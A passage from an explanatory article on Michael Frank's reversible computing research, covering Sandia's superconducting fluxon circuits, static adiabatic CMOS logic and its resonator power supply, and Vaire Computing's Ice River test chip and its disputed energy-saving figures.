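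Sandia funded the work with $1.5 million over three years, and a US defense research program later supported it. Sandia's plan for the later phase put Frank in charge of theory, Rupert Lewis of circuits and simulation, and Nancy Missert of fabrication and measurement. In April 2019, Frank challenged an audience in Grenoble to design a reversible memory cell for fluxons or prove it impossible. By July his group had a design that worked in simulation. Frank and Lewis (2022), in *The Asynchronous Ballistic Approach to Reversible Superconducting Logic*, credit DeBenedictis with the solution, which was to put a Josephson junction across the storage loop. Frank first made the junction twice as large as necessary, and the fluxons annihilated each other.

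The cell stores one fluxon. If an arriving fluxon has the opposite polarity, the two swap places, and if it has the same polarity, it bounces back. In both cases the outgoing fluxon carries the old bit and the cell holds the new one, so the cell never destroys a bit by overwriting it.

Lewis and colleagues called the cell "definitive proof" that at least one reversible operation was possible in this technology. That was too strong, since their evidence was a simulation and they had not yet measured the cell's energy loss. They had physically measured only properties of its components, such as the inductance and losses of niobium wiring between 1.4 and 8.4 kelvin. They also concluded that Sandia's own Josephson junctions would waste too much energy, and turned to an outside manufacturer, SeeQC. SeeQC made a version of the cell that could be reset, but in September 2022 Frank and Lewis still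 listed "empirical validation" among the remaining challenges.

A junction in ordinary superconducting logic loses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules each time it switches, and Lewis and colleagues estimated that reversible operation could reduce this about a thousandfold. Landauer's figure, kT ln 2, is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, so the reduced loss would still be about 2.5 times that figure.

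A memory cell with one port cannot compute by itself. Frank wrote a program that listed every reversible device with up to three ports and two internal states that conserves magnetic flux and treats both polarities alike. It found 39 types of three-port device that store their state as flux and 45 that store it in some other way. In May 2023, Frank and Lewis reported in *Ballistic Asynchronous Reversible Computing in Superconducting Circuits* that they had no circuits for the second group, and no set of devices that was both sufficient for any computation and known to be buildable. In a talk that month, *The Asynchronous Ballistic Approach to Reversible Computing in Superconductors*, they said they planned to simulate large numbers of random circuits and train a machine-learning model on the results to find the missing designs. A later Sandia abstract, *Superconducting Elements for Ballistic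 Reversible Computing*, reports working simulations of a controlled barrier and a rotary.

Other groups were working on related designs. Kevin Osborn and Waltraut Wustmann, at a government-funded laboratory in Maryland, simulated a gate that preserves or flips a fluxon's polarity while losing only 2.1 to 2.5 percent of its energy. *Fluxon transmission measurements of engineered long Josephson junctions for efficient computing* (2024) describes physical tests of fluxons traveling along lines meant for future gates, at 3.5 and 4.2 kelvin. The experimenters concluded that building the lines from separate cells probably limited their performance.

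Frank and Lewis also listed Hannah Earley, a Cambridge researcher who had left for a startup, among their outside collaborators.

### Static adiabatic logic and its power supply

Frank also continued to work on transistor circuits. The weakness of 2LAL was that a wire's voltage could drift while the wire was disconnected from its supply. If the voltage drifts by ΔV, reconnecting the wire wastes ½C(ΔV)² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. A large enough drift corrupts the bit, so the clock cannot safely be slowed very far or paused.

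In June 2020, Frank devised static two-level adiabatic logic (S2LAL), which keeps every wire connected to a supply at all times. He and colleagues, including Missert and Robert Brocato of Sandia's radio-frequency microsystems department, believed it was the first CMOS logic to be both fully static and, apart from leakage, fully adiabatic.

Two circuits take turns driving each wire. A forward circuit computes the wire's bit from the previous stage, and a reverse circuit recomputes the same bit from the next stage. One cycle takes eight ticks, each long enough for one voltage ramp:

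1. In tick 0, the forward circuit ramps the wire to its new value.
2. In tick 1, the next stage computes its own bit from that value.
3. In tick 2, the reverse circuit uses the next stage's bit to rebuild the wire's value on a separate internal wire.
4. In tick 3, the reverse circuit connects to the wire while the forward circuit disconnects. Both are at the same voltage, so there is no sudden current.
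5. The wire holds its value through tick 5, while other circuits use it to clear the previous stage. In tick 6, the reverse circuit ramps it back to its resting voltage.
6. In tick 7, the forward circuit takes over again.

S2LAL takes more time and more parts than 2LAL. It needs eight ramps per cycle and eight clocks, compared with four of each for 2LAL, and its basic AND gate has 14 transistors. An earlier static design by Younis was much slower, with 24 ticks per cycle and 30 clocks. Frank and colleagues argued that no fully static and fully adiabatic design could use fewer than eight ticks. They thought S2LAL might eventually lose less energy than 2LAL despite its complexity, but they had not yet tested this in simulations of large circuits or on a chip.

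S2LAL still needs a resonator to supply its ramps. Frank said in 2019 that recovering energy in the power supply was "almost the entire problem" and that nearly everyone in the field ignored it. With $250,000 from the Department of Energy in the first year, his group tried to build the required flat-topped wave by adding sine waves together. Six sine waves at odd multiples of the basic frequency can match the ideal shape to within 1.7 percent of the supply voltage. The group therefore coupled several simple resonators tuned to such frequencies, with an initial target of 230 kilohertz and 1.8 volts.

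Frank reported a Q factor of about 19,550 when the resonator was left to ring without power, far above the goal of 1,000. He called this a measured value, but the project's main aim was a simulated design and a physical prototype was only a stretch goal, so the figure may come from a simulation. The group had not yet designed a driver circuit efficient enough to keep the resonator running. (The project led to an oscillator patent in 2023.)

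### Making the case to industry

In September 2017 Frank published a general article on reversible computing in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, and the next month he lectured on it at Stanford. He later gave talks titled "Why reversible computing is the only way forward for general digital computing" and then, in 2021, "Reversible Computing: The Only Future for General Digital Computing".

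In the 2019 talk, Frank argued that signal energies in practical circuits would stop falling far above the thermal-noise limit, which he put at 1 or 2 electron volts for the gate of the smallest transistor. A practical logic signal has to charge wider transistors, several gates at once and the wires between them, which multiplies that energy by several hundred. Under the industry's 2015 projections, signal energies would therefore level off at around 1,000 electron volts. Frank estimated that a supercomputer performing 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second would draw more than 10 gigawatts with 2019 technology and more than 1 gigawatt with 2030 technology.

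This is a strong argument that conventional circuits will stop improving, but it does not show that reversible ones can replace them. Frank said that the engineering of fast, efficient reversible hardware was still in its infancy. The word "general" is also an important qualification, because specialized chips can save energy on particular tasks without reversible logic. *The Opportunities and Controversies of Reversible Computing* (2017), a magazine article from Sandia and the Air Force Research Laboratory, was more cautious than Frank's titles and warned of "myriad technical and political issues".

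Frank also wrote and edited the material on reversible computing in the 2017 to 2022 editions of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, an industry-wide forecast of chip technology. The 2017 edition states that reversible computing could greatly exceed the energy efficiency of every other approach to general-purpose computing if engineers can solve difficult problems such as tuning the resonators. Frank quoted this passage in his 2019 talk. The roadmap gave the subject a place in mainstream planning, but the passage is not independent support for Frank's views because he was responsible for it.

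### A conversation about the brain

On January 22, 2020, Frank spoke with Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on risks from AI. Carlsmith was investigating how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain at the tasks people perform. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) summarizes what Frank told him.

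Frank thought it reasonable to use Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on the number of bits the brain erases. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. But this limits the brain's computation only if its operations erase bits, so a brain that computed reversibly could perform more operations than this limit suggests.

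Frank saw no sign that biology attempts anything like reversible computing. Neurons lose a great deal of energy when they fire, and signaling in the brain relies on diffusion, whereas a reversible machine would use inertia to carry signals with little loss, as a fluxon circuit does. He acknowledged that some slow chemical processes near equilibrium might contribute to the brain's computation while losing less than kT per operation. There was no conclusive evidence either way, but he expected any such effects to make only a small difference to the work needed to simulate a brain. He leaned weakly toward thinking that a digital model of cognition could leave them out.

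He declined to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain, because he was not a neuroscientist and too little was known about which brain processes matter for thought. He also suggested that logic-gate operations might be a better unit for such estimates than the usual floating-point operations.

Frank told Carlsmith that the world had spent perhaps tens of millions of dollars on reversible computing over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing. He said the transition could take decades even after researchers solved the fundamental problems.

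## Why did he join Vaire Computing, and what have its chips shown?

The entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini and Hannah Earley, a reversible computing researcher from the University of Cambridge, founded Vaire Computing in London in 2021. Frank joined as senior scientist in July 2024. Vaire's website lists only Rosini and Earley as co-founders, though some reports also call Frank a founder.

Frank had ties to the company before he joined. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, Rosini first came across reversible computing in 2018, after meeting Frank. Earley had worked with Frank's Sandia group as an outside collaborator. Clarke reports in *Startup Vaire says first reversible computing chip due in a year* that Tom Knight, Frank's thesis advisor at MIT, was among the seed investors.

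Vaire has raised little money for a chip company, but a lot for one working on reversible computing. It spent its first three years out of public view, with $500,000 in funding, and announced a seed round of about $4 million in July 2024. By May 2025 it had raised $10 million in total and employed about 20 people, according to Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*, an article in Fortune.

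### Frank's case for a commercial chip

In October 2023, nine months before joining Vaire, Frank gave a talk in Dallas that explains why he thought industry would soon need reversible computing. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, calculated that the industry's roadmap left room for only about a twofold improvement in the switching energy of ordinary chips. Thermal noise would become a problem after about an eightfold improvement.

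Manufacturers could still pack more transistors into each chip but would struggle to cool the chips. If cooling did not improve, a processor core running at 3.18 gigahertz would have to slow to about 440 megahertz by 2037. In January 2025, Frank wrote on the technology forum Hacker News that conventional digital technology would stop improving within about a decade, and that within two decades nearly all digital computing would need to be reversible.

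AI made the problem more pressing. The talk very roughly compared the energy use of Nvidia's H100, a 700-watt AI chip, with the brain's. If one firing of a synapse does about as much work as one 8-bit arithmetic operation, the H100 is only about eight times less efficient than the brain.

AI also suits slow chips because much of its work involves similar calculations that can run in parallel. In a 2022 analysis, Earley found that reversible computers produce less heat when they run more slowly, according to Quanta Magazine. She told FirstPrinciples, a science website, that halving the clock speed cuts the energy to a quarter. That figure applies to energy used per second, because each operation takes half as much energy and the chip performs half as many operations in that time. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity, but the customer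 has to buy twice as many chips.

Frank wrote on Hacker News that his group at Sandia was satisfied that computing with fluxons was possible, but that it was much further from major commercial use than adiabatic CMOS.

### The oscillator patent

Frank also brought experience with efficient power supplies, which earlier reversible chips had lacked. On June 6, 2023, he and Robert Brocato received a patent, *Oscillator for adiabatic computational circuitry*, for the resonator they had developed at Sandia. The patent belongs to National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia, the company that runs the laboratory.

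An ordinary signal generator can easily produce the trapezoidal wave that adiabatic logic needs. But it can't store the energy that the logic returns on the downward ramp, so that energy still becomes heat.

A coil and a capacitor connected together can store it but produce only a sine wave, so the Sandia resonator adds together the waves of six such pairs. For a supply that swings between 0 and V, with ω equal to 2π times the clock frequency, the sum is

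v(t) = V[½ + (4√2/π²)(sin ωt + sin 3ωt/3² − sin 5ωt/5² − sin 7ωt/7² + sin 9ωt/9² + sin 11ωt/11²)]

The circuit produces this sum as follows:

1. Each coil-and-capacitor pair supplies one of the sine waves.
2. A transformer scales each wave. The ratio of turns in its windings sets the size of the term, and reversing a winding gives a minus sign.
3. The transformers' outputs, connected in series, add up to the trapezoidal wave that drives the logic.
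4. When the wave ramps down, charge returns from the logic and its energy goes back into the coils and capacitors.
5. An amplifier replaces the energy lost in each cycle.

Three more copies of the oscillator provide the other clocks that 2LAL needs. Each pair must offer little resistance to current at the other pairs' frequencies so that the pairs don't disturb one another. A designer can use fewer than six pairs, but the inventors thought at least three were needed for reasonable efficiency.

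The patent's results come from simulation. In the 2023 talk, Frank and Edwards reported a Q factor of about 3,000 for the resonator when it drove a simple model of a load, well below the 19,550 Frank had earlier reported for a resonator ringing without power. They listed a prototype as future work.

### How Ice River works

Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, puts a resonator and reversible logic on one piece of silicon. An unnamed manufacturer made it in a 22-nanometer CMOS process, several generations behind the most advanced. Earley said in Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that her team had put most of its effort into the resonator. The logic consisted of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a chain. She called it "relatively simple and unoptimized".

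The supply voltage ramps up to charge the wires and ramps down to recover that charge, as in Frank's earlier adiabatic designs. Here the charge returns to the on-chip resonator, and a driver circuit replaces the energy lost in each cycle.

Distributing the wave across the chip was another problem. Ordinary chips pass their clock signal through amplifying buffers, which would waste the energy that Vaire wants to recover. Ice River uses a network without buffers, but the wave can weaken and change shape as it travels. Vaire also did part of the design by hand because it lacked suitable software. Frank had worked on such software with Zulehner and Wille, and Thornton counts their system among the most complete for adiabatic circuits. However, it measures the number of gates and clocks, not energy.

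In *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank told Science News that Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply of this kind. He said neither part alone can reuse a meaningful amount of energy. An ordinary power supply cannot store the charge that reversible logic returns. Ordinary logic sends most of its charge to ground when it erases bits, which leaves little for a resonator to store.

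### What the measurements mean

News reports gave several different figures for Ice River's savings. Most of them agree once they are expressed in the same terms.

Vaire measures its circuits by a recovery factor, which Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as

R = energy used by the logic in a cycle / energy lost as heat in that cycle

An ordinary chip loses all the energy it uses, so its recovery factor is 1. The fraction of energy saved is 1 − 1/R.

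| Circuit | Type of result | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonator | Simulation | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array | Measurement | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | Measurement | 1.41 | 29% |

The 50 percent figure in Fortune's May 20, 2025 article came from computer simulations. The headline referred to "initial tests", but Kahn reported that test chips were still on their way from the factory. Two days later, BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip capable of recycling 50% of its* (2025) described the resonator as able to recycle half its energy, without distinguishing this prediction from a measurement.

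Science News reports that Vaire tested the chip in August 2025 and that it used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, which matches the result for the adder. Vaire presented its results at an industry conference on September 9. Quantum Zeitgeist, which gives the two measured factors, says they were announced on March 9, 2025, but that cannot be right if the chips were still in transit in May. The date may be a misreading of 3/9/2025, which means September 3 in Britain.

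A conventional circuit loses 1.77 times as much energy as Vaire's capacitor array. Quantum Zeitgeist also writes that the array can "reclaim 1.77 times the energy" a conventional circuit would lose, which is wrong because no circuit can recover more energy than it receives. The adder still turns about 71 percent of the energy it uses into heat, and the power supply has to replace that energy.

Reports differ on what Vaire compared the adder with. Science News says it was a regular chip, while Quantum Zeitgeist says the team compared the resonator's losses with those of a standard square-wave driver, which switches the voltage abruptly. If the resonator and the square-wave driver both drove the same reversible adder, the test shows that the resonator recovers energy, but not that the whole circuit uses less energy than an ordinary adder, which needs fewer transistors.

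Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a 2016 co-author of Frank's, had told Kahn that a significant advance would require beating a conventional chip with standard circuits and clocking. Earley said Vaire's second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area, which suggests that Ice River had not achieved that.

Even so, the result is better evidence than the field had before. Frank estimated a much larger saving for FlatTop, but his estimate left out the resonator. Vaire measured Ice River's saving with the resonator on the chip, running at 500 megahertz, about 6,000 times FlatTop's intended speed. Vaire wants to reach 1 gigahertz in a later chip.

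### The 4,000-fold projection

Vaire's long-term goal is far more ambitious. Earley says in Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy* (2025) that the approach could in principle allow a 4,000-fold improvement over the next 10 to 15 years.

On January 14, 2025, colanderman (2025), a Hacker News user who had simulated adiabatic circuits, questioned this. Colanderman argued that such circuits typically cut energy use by about a factor of ten, and that making the logic reversible adds only around 20 percent to the savings from gradual charging.

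Frank replied that the 20 percent was misleading. If a partly adiabatic circuit saves 79 percent of the energy and a reversible one saves 99 percent, the first loses 21 percent and the second only 1 percent. The reversible circuit can then do 21 times as much work on the same power.

The arithmetic is correct, but colanderman had meant that the reversible circuit would lose a fifth less than the other one. That raises the saving from 79 to about 83 percent and makes the reversible circuit only 1.25 times as efficient. The two disagreed mostly about which circuits to compare. colanderman's estimate came from positive feedback adiabatic logic, the design that Łukowski and colleagues simulated. Frank answered that he had many criticisms of that design, and that studies had found 2LAL about ten times better than other adiabatic circuits.

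They agreed that adiabatic circuits save more energy at lower speeds. Colanderman's formula gives an adiabatic circuit's energy use as 4fRC times that of ordinary CMOS, where f is the clock frequency and RC is the charging time of a wire. An ordinary gate stops working when f exceeds about 1/(5RC). To save a factor of 4,000 through speed alone, an adiabatic circuit would have to run about 3,200 times slower than that limit. For a wire with an RC of 10 picoseconds, this means about 6 megahertz instead of 20 gigahertz.

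Leakage limits how much energy slow charging can save. Frank wrote that the largest possible saving is on the order of the square root of the transistors' on/off ratio, meaning how much better they conduct when on than when off. A 4,000-fold saving would then need a ratio of around 16 million.

Frank traced the 4,000-fold figure to his 2023 talk with Edwards and said that it included some benefit from better manufacturing. Their chart gives a total of 4,951, and its energies imply this breakdown:

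4,951 ≈ 2.03 × 6 × 405

The factor of 2.03 comes from improvements in ordinary chips between 2022 and 2037. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts gives another factor of about 6, which conventional circuits could also gain. Adiabatic switching contributes the remaining factor of 405. Its advantage falls to a factor of about 100 against a conventional circuit running at its optimal voltage, although Frank and Edwards warned that thermal noise might make such a circuit unreliable.

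The comparison also assumes that each layer of silicon uses only a hundredth of a watt. At higher power the circuits run faster, which shrinks the adiabatic advantage. Frank's answer, as in his thesis, is to stack many layers in one package, each running slowly and producing little heat.

Frank and Edwards called their results preliminary. They used what they called crude transistor models, ignored current leaking through the gates, did not count the extra circuitry that a reversible design needs, and had not yet included a resonator. Frank wrote on Hacker News that detailed simulations of test circuits had confirmed savings of about this size, but he said elsewhere in the discussion that such results assumed ideal waveforms and power delivery. He acknowledged that the resonator's Q limits the saving in practice.

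A resonator loses 2π/Q of its stored energy in each cycle, so a Q of 3,000 means a loss of about 0.21 percent. By a rough calculation, this loss limits the recovery factor to about 480 if the logic uses all the stored energy, compared with the 1.41 that Ice River's adder reached. A factor of 405 allows a total loss of only 0.25 percent, and the resonator alone would account for most of that. Vaire expects a future micromechanical resonator to recover 99.97 percent of its energy, which would leave much more room for losses in the logic.

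The alternative that colanderman preferred, raising the voltage in steps by switching between capacitors, would also fall short. By colanderman's estimate, a circuit with n steps can save at most 1 − 1/n of the energy and needs n − 1 large capacitors, so cutting energy use a hundredfold would take 99 of them.

Other engineers accept the physics but doubt that the technology will be economical. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, found the Ice River result "quite exciting" but told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and will take a long time to become mainstream. Packing cooler chips closely together can make up for their slowness, but it raises the cost. According to Vaire's white paper, the chips need slightly more silicon and run at a slightly lower frequency. That may be true for small energy savings, but the 4,000-fold projection assumes far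 slower operation.

Erik DeBenedictis, who now runs Zettaflops, said Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had "a challenge ahead". He was Frank's colleague and co-author at Sandia, so he is not a complete outsider. Thornton, writing in August 2026, doubts that adiabatic circuits will suit general-purpose processors. He expects them to work best in hardware that constantly repeats the same operations, with conventional circuits handling control. This view fits Vaire's plans for AI better than it fits Frank's claim that reversible computing is the only future for general digital computing.

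### Vaire since Ice River

Vaire plans to sell its own chips and license its resonator to other designers. It wants existing software to run unchanged, with the hardware making each operation reversible. FirstPrinciples reports that the company hopes to have a competitive chip in 2027 or 2028.

In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept and the company as a small team with seed funding. As of late 2026, Vaire does not appear to have published measurements from a second chip.

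The company has attracted more attention since. It lists a January 2026 article, "The Future Is Reversible", in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine. In September, MIT Technology Review included Earley in its annual list of innovators under 35. Vaire's staff now includes Steve Pawlowski, who once led a reversible computing team at Intel Labs. Rosini had told Kahn that none of the leading chip companies he approached when he was starting Vaire was actively working on reversible computing.
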